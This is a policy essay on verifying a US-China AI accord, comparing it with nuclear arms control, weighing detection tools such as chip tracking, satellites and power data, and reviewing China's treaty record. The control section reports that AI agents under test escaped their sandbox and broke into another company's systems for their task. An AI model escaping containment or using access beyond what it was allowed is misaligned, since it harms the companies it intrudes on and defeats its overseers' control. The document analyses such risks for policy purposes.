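Of the features in the table, the end state may matter most, because it determines how much a country loses if the other side cheats. Officials and experts look to both the American nuclear monopoly and Cold War deterrence for clues about superintelligence, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. During the monopoly, the Soviet Union had strong reason to catch up, but once each superpower could destroy the other, extra bombs changed little and both could accept some limits with little risk.

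One study in Hatz's review argues that the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) became possible only after that change. Most countries that joined promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. According to the study, the superpowers wanted such a treaty once they were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else. It argues that a similar deal on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

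Nobody knows whether AI will settle into a balance like that. Horowitz and Kahn think AI's value rises gradually with performance, whereas even a crude bomb transforms a country's position. If they are right, minor cheating would bring a country only a small gain, and an accord could survive some uncertainty. They accept that superintelligence could give the first country to build it a lasting advantage, but call the idea ambiguous and unproven. A government that expects such an advantage will demand far better verification than one that doesn't.

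### How good is the nuclear record?

Panda and LaRoche also object that people who want to copy the nuclear system give it too much credit. President Kennedy predicted in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade, and today there are nine. It is tempting to credit the NPT and the IAEA's inspectors. But as Minval's translation recounts, many countries stopped for other reasons:

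- South Korea and Taiwan gave up early programmes under heavy American pressure, which included threats to withdraw military support.
- Israel bombed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes.
- Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive.
- Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies.
- South Africa dismantled six warheads as apartheid ended.

India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined enough to build the bomb anyway. Luck also helped prevent nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo, and nuclear-armed American fighters went to escort a U-2 that had strayed over the Soviet Union.

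This history is more useful for judging a plan to keep AI from other countries than a deal between Washington and Beijing. The United States could threaten South Korea and Taiwan because they depended on it for protection. China does not depend on the United States in this way, so an accord relying on similar pressure would be much weaker against it. The two governments could still jointly pressure smaller countries if they agreed on what to stop.

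Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear system as an export cartel whose members control materials that other countries need and supply them only for peaceful purposes. They argue that this can't work for AI because other countries will eventually get chips elsewhere or need fewer of them. This is a good objection to keeping AI from the rest of the world for decades. It is a weaker objection to an accord between the two countries with most of the chips, because the accord would only need to limit what those two countries do.

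Horowitz and Kahn would rather work through bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for air travel. Governments follow those standards largely because they all want safe flights. But a limit on frontier AI would require a government to give up a possible advantage over a rival, and standards bodies have little experience arranging that.

In her War on the Rocks essay, Gibbons points to what the American military calls surety, which means keeping nuclear weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control". Armed forces guard the weapons and build systems to prevent unauthorized use. AI companies, by contrast, make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models.

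Control can also fail before a release. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed test environment. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get information for their task. Gibbons concludes that nuclear weapons are much easier to keep under control than advanced AI. The parties to a nuclear treaty can usually treat a violation as a government's decision, but the parties to an AI accord would also have to decide what to do about a breach that nobody ordered.

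### Learning from a different technology

Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can teach something even when the two things differ a good deal. Her review describes researchers borrowing concepts such as deterrence to work out exactly where AI is different. Researchers also learn from failures. The study that examines the NPT concludes from the Baruch Plan that a rival will reject an arrangement that locks in the other side's lead, a lesson that depends more on how governments treat each other than on uranium.

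A second study examines Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concludes that even security as tight as Los Alamos's would leave rivals close behind an AI project. This weakens the case for Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead for safety work, since the lead might be too short. Past proposals can also make radical ideas easier to discuss. The United States once offered to hand its atomic industry to an international authority, so a similar proposal for AI is not unthinkable.

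The nuclear precedent for sharing safety technology may not hold for AI. Klyman and Piliero want the United States and China to share such technology, as they say Washington shared with Moscow permissive action links, which are coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. But a study of nuclear safety cooperation in Hatz's review found that sharing became harder as the technology became more complex, because helping the other side could reveal sensitive information. A government can describe a lock without explaining the bomb, but it may find it harder to explain how to make a model obey its instructions without helping the other side build a more useful model.

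Hatz's reply is a good answer to the claim that nuclear history is irrelevant to AI. But it isn't enough to justify copying a nuclear institution, because that also requires the two technologies to be alike in the ways that made the institution work.

### Two kinds of inspection

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" often mix two jobs that nuclear inspectors do under different rules. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) explains the difference.

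The IAEA uses safeguards to check that a country's civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. Inspectors try to find out in good time whether anyone has diverted enough nuclear material to make a weapon possible. A country breaks the rules if inspectors find that it has diverted material, or if it refuses safeguards it is obliged to accept. Most countries under safeguards have promised not to build a bomb.

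In arms control, rivals agree on what each may have and how each will check the other's compliance. Verification methods vary widely. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles allowed very intrusive inspections, while the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is designed to detect explosions from a distance.

A cap on American and Chinese training runs would be arms control. Neither country has given up frontier AI, and each would want to judge for itself whether the other was staying under the limit. An agency like the IAEA would better suit an agreement in which countries without frontier AI promised not to develop it in return for access to its benefits. Inspectors verifying a cap could still borrow safeguards techniques, for example to check whether a company was secretly training a new model in a data centre it had declared for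 answering customers' questions.

Panda and McKeon argue that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has. They advise specialists to prepare methods before governments are ready to negotiate, and they propose an exchange of experts on verification. One precedent is the Joint Verification Experiments of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Such an exchange could save years if one government decided it wanted a limit, though it could not make either government want one.

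### What has changed since 1946

The United States and China are closer in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in nuclear weapons in 1946, when only the United States had them. Both the United States and China now have powerful models. A cap on future models would not require either country to destroy anything, so each would give up less at the start, but they would still have to agree on whether China could catch up first.

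The country that is behind may also be more willing to stop than the Soviet Union was. Stalin was probably set on having a bomb, but there is no comparable evidence that Beijing is determined to build superintelligence first. This may be the most hopeful difference, but also one of the least certain, because Chinese leaders could change their minds if they came to believe the first superintelligence would decide the contest.

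AI inspections would threaten different secrets from nuclear ones. Stalin worried that inspectors would help American bombers. That matters less for China, which has nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and a very large data centre is hard to hide from satellites. But an inspector inside one might learn how a company trains its models, or help someone steal them. Both governments would probably worry about that, since each already accuses the other of misconduct over technology.

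A limit on AI would threaten enormous investments by American companies, which makes a deal harder now. No company was selling atomic power in 1946, so an international authority would not have taken away a profitable business. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than creating an international system. An American president would struggle to promise Beijing a limit that the US government had not been willing to impose on its own companies.

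The two governments do share an interest in keeping a dangerous capability from others, which helped the superpowers in the 1960s. Both say they worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. But to keep the most dangerous future models from criminals and terrorists, Beijing would have to stop Chinese companies from publishing those models' weights, and Washington would have to replace its companies' voluntary promises with rules.

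## Could a breach of an AI accord be detected in time?

A breach on the largest scale would probably be detected today, because a government can hardly hide several hundred thousand chips and their power supply. Smaller breaches are much easier to hide. Because developers need less compute every year to reach the same capability, a limit that inspectors can check in 2026 may be impossible to check by 2030. Detection also depends on how much each government is willing to show the other.

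Daley considers a demanding case in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute, and to let a joint technical body monitor it. Any undeclared run above that amount is a breach. Laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large clusters keep records that nobody can alter without leaving traces. The joint body compares these records with chip inventories and asks for access if it finds a discrepancy.

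This agreement requires only disclosure, so neither country has to stop building. Daley assumes that both governments would accept some monitoring to avoid being surprised, which is plausible if they expect the race to stay close. He concedes that a government that expects its lead to become permanent would have little reason to take part.

### What a large run needs

Suppose the agreed amount is 10^27 operations and a developer wants to finish in 90 days. That is about 7.8 million seconds, so its chips must perform about 1.3 × 10^20 operations every second. An Nvidia H100 can perform at most about 10^15 a second, but chips lose time waiting for data and for each other, so assume 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The developer then needs about 320,000 chips. At 1.4 kW each, including cooling and networking, they draw about 450 MW.

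A developer could use fewer chips by spreading the same run over a year, which would take about 80,000 chips and 110 MW. Newer chips would also reduce the number needed because each does more work, though each draws more power. Any of these versions would still be a large industrial project.

### Finding the chips

Chips are easiest to count at the factory, because TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips and only three companies make the fast memory they use. Koopmanschap and Barten (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026) therefore think that a treaty body could follow every new chip from production to a monitored data centre.

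Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to small companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That is three times as many as the 10^27 run needs, although the missing chips are unlikely to be in one place.

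An honest Chinese inventory would also include smuggled chips, so Washington might have to promise not to punish their owners. American officials would have to rely on Chinese records of Huawei-designed chips unless inspectors could visit the factories.

A trusted server can help establish where a chip is by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. If a registered chip stopped replying, inspectors would have a reason to visit, but this method would not alert them to chips that were never registered.

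Satellites can look for data centres. One with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 MW and needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. One with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of cooling unit found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. One image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed every one below that size. This single study used public images, so intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody was trying to hide the data centres in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten say that a determined government might conceal even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

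Electricity records help identify data centres, if the power company hands them over, because a data centre uses roughly the same amount of power day and night, unlike an office building. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also use power steadily, and Ansari knows of no published study measuring how often power data would raise a false alarm.

### Checking what known chips are doing

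Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips have been doing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out the design on which much later work builds. (Chinchilla is a language model.) It has three parts:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip records a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The fingerprint, called a hash, is a short code that reveals nothing useful about the weights but matches only those weights.
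2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights along the way. For every fingerprint, it must produce a transcript that would have led to those weights. Inspectors test this by repeating parts of the run on computers that both sides trust.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, read their logs and look for physical tampering. Owners who don't want inspectors inside a data centre can send the chips to a neutral site.

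Random checks work well against very large runs. The 320,000 chips in the example are about 1.6% of the world's 20.2 million, so inspectors who opened 145 chips at random would have a 90% chance of picking at least one that took part in the run. Smaller runs require more checks. Shavit estimated that to detect a run of about 10^25 operations anywhere in the world, inspectors would have to check 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take about 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021.

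Several parts of the design don't exist yet. Researchers still need a secure and efficient way to show that a transcript is genuine. People also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit thought some chips would have to be exempt until inspectors could reliably tell that work from training. Anyone planning to cheat would want their chips exempted.

Chips might also help verify an accord. Some already use a secret key, built in at the factory, to sign a statement of what software they are running. A treaty would need much stronger versions of this. On the H100, according to Ansari, the relevant security feature doesn't yet cover work spread over many chips, which is how developers train every frontier model. China would also have to trust security features designed in America, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's.

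Devices outside the chip avoid some of that problem, because both governments could take them apart before installing them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a box that records the data passing through a cluster's network cables, so that inspectors can later check it against the declared work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests another approach, measuring the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 while it trained models, answered queries and did unrelated work. In some cases, the researchers hid training inside a declared query service. That is the right kind of test, but one chip in a laboratory is very different from a data centre run by a government that wants to deceive the inspectors.

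### People who know

A large secret project needs many people, and any of them might talk. If each person who knows about an illegal run has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87% when 200 people know and 18% when 20 know. These numbers are invented and assume that people decide independently, but real people influence each other, and fear could keep all 200 silent. A reporting scheme would probably work less well in China, where the state has more power over people who speak to foreigners.

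Governments could also interview staff regularly and use their ordinary spies. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, so others might notice if a group of them disappeared into a secret programme.

### How the tools fit together

In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think each layer could eventually check compliance on its own. If three layers each had an independent 50% chance of catching a breach, together they would catch it 88% of the time.

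That calculation applies only if all three layers are designed to detect the same kind of breach. A government can lie about a run it has declared, leave out a run at a known data centre, or build a data centre nobody knows about. If inspectors would catch 99% of cheating at known sites but only 20% at hidden ones, a government that wants to cheat would do best to build a hidden site, so the system is only 20% effective. Baker and colleagues call this the weak link. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the eight proposals they compared focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones.

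The table sorts the tools by how ready they are, based on these three assessments.

| Tool | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| On-site inspections, staff interviews and whistleblower programmes | Usable now |
| Satellite images and power records | Usable now for large sites |
| Chip registers and software that checks location | Need engineering, but no basic research |
| Recognising training from a cluster's power use and data traffic | Works if the owner cooperates, unproven if the owner cheats |
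| Reliable training transcripts, compute meters on chips and treaty-grade signed statements | Need years of research and development |
| Chips that start a large run only with both governments' approval | Speculative |

Ansari concludes that the tools a treaty most needs are the least mature. He cites an estimate that compute meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in all. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about the eventual result but agree that a cheat could probably get around the chip features and outside devices until researchers make substantial progress.

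Research on verification doesn't commit anyone to a limit on AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm, but they still want the government to speed up work on verification.

### The target gets smaller

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to be able to halt AI development, cites estimates that the compute required falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. The next table uses the lowest estimate and the same 90-day run.

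| Years from now | Compute needed | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 320,000 | 450 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 107,000 | 150 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 36,000 | 50 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 12,000 | 17 MW |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 4,000 | 6 MW |

After two years, a developer needs only a ninth of the chips. Between the third and fourth years, the site becomes too small for the satellite method described above. Compute meters might take five and a half to eight years. If the trend continued that long, a developer could match today's 10^27 model with about 760 chips after five and a half years or about 50 after eight, so the meters would arrive too late to be used to police that level of capability.

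Lowering the compute limit would keep the rule up to date, but it would not make the hidden site any bigger. Shavit and Baker and colleagues suggest watching the largest training runs at any given time instead. Those runs produce the newest capabilities and will probably still need a great many chips. Baker and colleagues expect older capabilities to spread eventually, and want governments to use the delay to prepare defences. This approach makes sense for an accord meant to give warning, but does little for one meant to prevent a particular capability from ever being developed.

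Training a model across many sites creates another gap in detection. Developers normally keep the chips for a run close together because they exchange so much data, but new methods reduce that traffic. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to ten billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than frontier ones. Splitting up a very large run removes some clues but creates others, because every extra site needs staff, equipment and a cover story.

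Some AI gains don't require a large training run. A developer can train an existing model further for a particular task, teach it with another model's answers, or let it work for longer on each problem. Each of these methods may use far less compute than the limit, or compute that the limit doesn't count. A rule based on the size of training runs would therefore miss some of the progress that worries governments.

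Once a forbidden model exists, no inspector can confirm that every copy has been deleted. Barnett puts the weights of the largest openly published models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and says that proving deletion is an unsolved problem.

### How much warning?

Because no one can verify that a model has been deleted, a breach discovered after the training run ends may be impossible to undo. Daley says that finding a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Shavit's basic scheme is too slow by that standard, since it aims to catch a run within about a month of its end. To catch runs sooner, he suggests looking for evidence at a fraction of the limit and sampling chips continually. If the alarm level were a tenth of the limit, a 90-day run would pass it on day nine.

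Even then, the governments would have little time to respond. Suppose inspectors visit every 30 days and need another 30 to rule out innocent explanations. A 90-day training run that began just after a visit could be two-thirds complete before anyone made an accusation. The consultants of 1946 expected two or three years of warning if a country diverted fuel from a power reactor.

Better algorithms shorten the breakout time too. If they became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a developer that still had 320,000 chips could finish in ten days what now takes 90. Monthly visits would be too infrequent to catch that in time, so a known data centre of this size would need continuous monitoring. A secret data centre offers a better chance of early warning in one respect, because its owner has to buy the chips, arrange the power and put up the building before training can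 start. Intelligence agencies could have many months to notice.

### When inspection is also spying

Some of these gaps would close if inspectors could inspect anything anywhere, but neither government is likely to allow that. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare partly because of a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to confirm compliance, but what they see may also help their own government in a war or an arms race. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) quote Coe and Vaynman on the danger that openness "might also reveal vulnerabilities".

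The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Daley takes an example from Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compared missiles in silos with biological weapons. Silos are large, don't move and have no civilian use, so a country can count them by satellite without learning much else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector who examines one may learn a company's trade secrets. That is one reason the treaty banning biological weapons still has no standing inspection system.

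Outsiders can see an AI data centre, but the same chips may be used to serve customers, train a new model and do military work. An inspector checking the size of one training run could also learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its shortages are and how a leading laboratory trains its models.

The usual proposal is to build checks that reveal only whether a developer complied. A sealed computer could test the developer's records and output only "pass" or "fail". Daley calls this property filterability, and wants the inspected country to be able to confirm what information left the building. He describes recent work that reduced leaks in six narrow tasks, but says nobody has shown that the approach would hold against a government.

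Daley argues more broadly that progress on one verification problem can make another worse. Suppose AI gets much better at finding illegal runs in power and network data. The same software could also reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments and how often its chips fail. The inspected country then shares less, so the other side becomes less certain and asks for more access. Politicians who dislike the accord can cite the remaining doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, as some did over underground nuclear tests before 1963.

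The danger is real, and the history of the test ban supports each part of it. But Daley claims only that an improvement can make matters worse, and some improvements should help with both detection and secrecy. A sealed test that produced one trustworthy answer would give inspectors more certainty and reveal less to spies. A high compute limit also reduces the need for intrusion, because inspectors looking for a 450 MW project don't need to understand every small experiment. The cycle Daley describes is most likely under strict limits, where minor cheating matters and inspectors need to see nearly everything.

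Daley recommends that the two countries start testing equipment together before they fix their negotiating positions. Scientists did this for nuclear tests, but their work took two decades. If a given capability needs only a ninth as much hardware after two years, an AI project would have to move much faster.

### Which accords could be checked?

Incident notification needs the least checking. Neither government could prove that the other had reported everything, but a country that suffers a serious cyberattack will usually know about it and can ask why it was not notified. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight at all, though they regard such agreements as fragile. To check compliance, Washington and Beijing would still have to define an incident, which they have not done.

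An accord requiring disclosure of large training runs is the most demanding that existing tools could support. Inventories, satellites, power records and inspectors would give each side a good chance of noticing an undeclared run of 10^27 operations, as long as both allowed visits to known data centres. Neither side would have to learn what the model was for. The chance of detection would fall as training became more efficient, unless the governments cared only about the largest runs at any given time.

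A cap on compute relies on the same evidence, but inspectors would have to measure a declared run accurately enough to tell 9 × 10^26 operations from 1.1 × 10^27. There would also be more to gain from hiding a run. NIPP argues that counting weapons and capping their number is the wrong model for AI, because countries compete over inputs such as chips, factories, talent and energy. This is partly right, because inspectors cannot count better methods, although they can count chips.

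A cap on what models can do would be harder still to verify, because someone would have to test models before their release. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried out confidential tests with Anthropic, according to Baker and colleagues, so such testing is feasible when a developer cooperates. But a test covers only the model the developer hands over.

A halt would be simple to check if both countries switched off their AI chips, because inspectors could confirm that the chips were off without seeing any code. Barnett suggests this as a last resort, but it would also shut down every service that depends on AI. If existing models kept running, inspectors would have to tell ordinary use from training, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a state running its own data centres might make the two hard to tell apart.

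Hidden sites would be the main weakness of a halt. One of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten review would ban training above 10^24 operations. A 90-day run of that size takes about 320 chips and less than half a megawatt, too little for satellites to detect. Barnett thinks a halt lasting more than a few months would also require limits on research, since better methods would keep reducing the compute a cheat needs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that monitoring declared chips can't stop people from developing better methods in a secret data centre and using them there. Inspectors would have to interview researchers regularly, but would learn little this way about anyone who had moved to a country outside the accord.

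## How has China kept its international commitments?

China has carried out most World Trade Organization (WTO) rulings against it, though sometimes years late. It rejected a 2016 ruling on the South China Sea outright. Many other cases are harder to judge because the main accuser is the US government, China's chief rival, which often keeps its evidence secret.

A tribunal's ruling is the best evidence that a country broke a rule, because the judges invited both sides to argue. An independent measurement, such as a satellite photograph or an air sample, can show what happened but often not who ordered it. A rival government's allegation may rest on excellent intelligence, but outsiders can't check it.

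### Nuclear and missile exports

China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1992 as one of the five countries the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. In return, those five promise not to help anyone else get them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

Most historians of Pakistan's bomb believe that China gave it a weapon design and some enriched uranium in the early 1980s. China had not yet joined the NPT, so the transfer did not break a treaty promise. After China joined, one of its state companies sold about 5,000 ring magnets, which are centrifuge parts, to a Pakistani uranium enrichment laboratory that did not admit international inspectors. American intelligence discovered the sale, and Chinese officials said their leaders had not known about it. In May 1996 China promised not to assist nuclear facilities outside international safeguards, and Washington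 dropped its threat of sanctions.

China seems to have largely kept that promise. In 1997 it issued its first nuclear export rules and told Washington that it would end nuclear cooperation with Iran, including work on a plant to prepare uranium for enrichment. In 2004 it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree not to sell reactors to countries that keep part of their nuclear industry closed to inspectors. China later sold Pakistan more reactors anyway, arguing that an older contract covered them. The United States and others disputed this, but the reactors are under inspection. In its yearly review of how other countries keep arms control agreements, the U.S. State Department (2025) did not list China among the countries with problems under the NPT.

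The promise to negotiate on disarmament is too vague to show much about whether China has kept its commitments, because the treaty does not say when a country has to start negotiating. China refuses limits on its arsenal, which is still smaller than America's. An American official told a UN-backed conference in February 2026 that the two arsenals might be equal within four or five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

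China's promises on missiles caused more trouble. In 1992 it agreed to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kg for 300 km. The United States then accused China of sending Pakistan parts for the M-11 missile. China advertised the M-11 as flying just under 300 km with a load of more than 500 kg, but it could fly further with a lighter warhead. In 1994 China agreed to judge missiles by their "inherent capability", which closed this loophole. In 2000 it promised not to help any country develop missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and in 2002 it published a list of controlled exports.

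Washington's main complaint was no longer about whole missiles, but it kept accusing Chinese companies of selling parts and materials. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reports that the United States sanctioned three Chinese companies in 2021 for sales that could help missile programmes in Iran, North Korea and Syria. In July 2026 it added a Chinese carbon-fibre maker to a list of sanctioned suppliers, according to the Kyrgyz news site 24.KG. These are a rival's allegations, and they usually concern companies. It is hard to tell whether Beijing approved the sales, failed to notice them or chose not to look.

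Evan Medeiros, a China specialist who later worked in Barack Obama's White House, studied these promises in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007). He found that American pressure and incentives did much to bring China into the system of export controls, and that Chinese officials and experts gradually came to see some value in it. China began keeping its nuclear promises sooner than its missile ones. It was least willing to forgo a sale that served an important relationship, as with Pakistan, or when it was angry about American arms sales to Taiwan.

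### The alleged nuclear test of 2020

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every nuclear explosion, however small. China and the United States both signed it but never ratified it, and it can't enter into force until they do. Both have said they observe a moratorium on testing. Under international law, a country that has signed a treaty should not defeat its purpose while ratification is pending, so a secret test would arguably breach that obligation.

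On 6 February 2026, the day after the last American–Russian nuclear treaty lapsed, senior State Department official Thomas DiNanno accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, called this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. DiNanno said China had used decoupling, which muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large cavern. This method had worried negotiators in the 1950s.

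The organisation that monitors the ban, the CTBTO, answered the same day. Its head, Robert Floyd, said its network had detected nothing that looked like a nuclear test on that date, according to *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026). On 17 February he said the network had picked up two very small tremors, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify nuclear explosions only from about 500 tonnes of TNT upwards, and these tremors were far below that. The CTBTO (2026) could not assess their cause "with confidence". The estimated positions it published are about 60 km apart, though such faint tremors are hard to locate.

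American officials based their case on data from a monitoring station in Kazakhstan, which recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor near Lop Nur, China's old test site. They said the tremor resembled past explosions more than earthquakes, and that it looked like a single blast, whereas mines usually set off a series. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR examined the signal independently. Liang recounts that it found a pattern that could fit either an explosion or an earthquake. With good data from only one station, NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

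The tremor's small size does not rule out a Chinese nuclear test. Liang cites an American scientific review which estimated that muffling an explosion in rock, known as decoupling, can make it look 20 to 40 times smaller. A muffled test of 200 tonnes could therefore look like one of five to ten tonnes. But by the same logic, almost any faint tremor near Lop Nur could be a hidden test, so the possibility of muffling is not evidence that one took place.

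China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) cited Floyd's first statement as proof that nothing had happened. But his statement did not rule out a small test, which his network would miss. The ministry also called the accusation a pretext for new American tests. Donald Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing, and DiNanno mentioned that decision just before making his accusation. So the United States had a motive to publish the claim, although it could still be true.

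Closer monitoring could have settled the matter. The Los Angeles Times reported that, according to American officials, China refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States accepts near its own site in Nevada. China does host stations of the international network, and Floyd praised its "growing partnership" with his organisation after visiting some of them. But inspectors can visit the site of a suspicious tremor only once the treaty is in force, and the United States is also holding that up. The test remains an allegation, since independent measurements indicate that a tremor occurred but do not support the American explanation of it.

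### Biological and chemical weapons

China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984. Members must destroy any biological weapons they have and exchange information every year, but no inspectors check whether they comply.

The U.S. State Department believes that China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, which would have been some years after it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. The department says China turned several agents into weapons, including ricin, anthrax and plague. China maintains that it never had such a programme, and has not mentioned one in the yearly reports it has filed under the convention since 1989. The department says it lacks the information to judge whether China destroyed the weapons it allegedly made. It also objects to toxin research at Chinese military medical institutions, some of it on marine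 toxins that China leaves out of its reports.

The same American report describes Russia and North Korea as "in violation" of the convention, but says only that China's research "raises concerns". The convention allows toxin research for medical or defensive purposes.

The American compliance reports publish little of the evidence behind them. *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, from the Federation of American Scientists, criticized the 2020 edition for this. China has also hurt its own case. According to The Washington Times (2021), its officials failed to join a 2020 video meeting on American concerns about biological weapons, citing technical problems, the first time in four years that Beijing had refused such a meeting.

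The Chemical Weapons Convention has much better checks. An international organisation in The Hague inspects chemical plants and has carried out hundreds of inspections in China since the convention took effect in 1997. The main American concern is Chinese research on drugs and toxins that could knock people out or kill them. Hernández and Quinn reported that in 2022 the State Department reached no conclusion on whether China was complying. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023) describes the country as a victim of chemical weapons that has always wanted a complete ban. Japan used them there during the Second World War and left many behind. No inspection has led to a public finding that China broke the convention. But inspectors mostly visit the sites a country declares, and much of the disputed research would be legal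 if its purpose were medical.

### The South China Sea

China, the Philippines, Vietnam and others claim islands and reefs in the South China Sea. From late 2013 China piled sand onto seven reefs in the Spratly Islands to make artificial islands, three of them with long runways. In September 2015, Xi Jinping stood beside Obama at the White House and said that the construction did not target any country and that China "does not intend to pursue militarization".

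In December 2016 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, published satellite images showing what appeared to be anti-aircraft guns on all seven islands. In 2018 American officials said China had put anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on the three largest. The guns are visible in commercial photographs, so the case does not depend on American intelligence.

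Beijing replied that it was entitled to defend its own territory and that the American warships nearby were the real militarisation. The defence ministry compared the weapons to a slingshot a householder gets ready when someone swaggers up to the front door. Xi's wording allows that answer, because he described an intention and didn't define "militarization". But few people who heard him would have expected missiles within three years, so China went against at least the plain meaning of what he said.

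In July 2016 a five-member tribunal in The Hague ruled on a case the Philippines had brought under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China ratified in 1996. The tribunal found that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to the resources of most of the sea, and that it had violated Philippine rights by interfering with fishing and oil exploration and by building an artificial island on Mischief Reef. The convention let China exclude military activities from such cases, but the tribunal noted that Chinese leaders, including Xi in Washington, had insisted that the construction was civilian, which helped the Philippines win.

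China refused to take part in the arbitration, arguing that the dispute was really about sovereignty, which the convention does not cover. The tribunal considered that objection and ruled that it could hear most of the case. Its award is binding, but China called it "null and void" and still occupies Mischief Reef.

China did comply with one part of the ruling for a while. In late 2016 it let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal, where the tribunal had said they had a right to fish. It presented this as a gesture to the new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, who had set the ruling aside to improve relations. Chinese ships later drove fishermen away again.

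### Hong Kong

In the Joint Declaration of 1984, Britain agreed to return Hong Kong to China in 1997. China declared that the city would have a high degree of autonomy, with its own courts, and that its way of life would stay unchanged for 50 years. Both governments registered the declaration as a treaty with the United Nations. The treaty created no court or inspectors, and the joint committee that oversaw the handover stopped work at the start of 2000.

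For two decades Hong Kong kept its own courts, currency and press, although Beijing resisted demands for fully democratic elections. After huge protests in 2019, China bypassed the local legislature and imposed a national security law on the city in June 2020. In 2021 it restricted elections to candidates approved as patriots. Courts have since jailed many opposition politicians, and newspapers critical of Beijing have closed.

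Britain declared in March 2021 that China was in a state of "ongoing non-compliance" with the declaration. Britain is a party to the dispute, and no tribunal has ruled on it, but nobody disputes the facts, because China published the laws itself. In 2022 the UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, called on Hong Kong to repeal the security law, though it was applying a different treaty.

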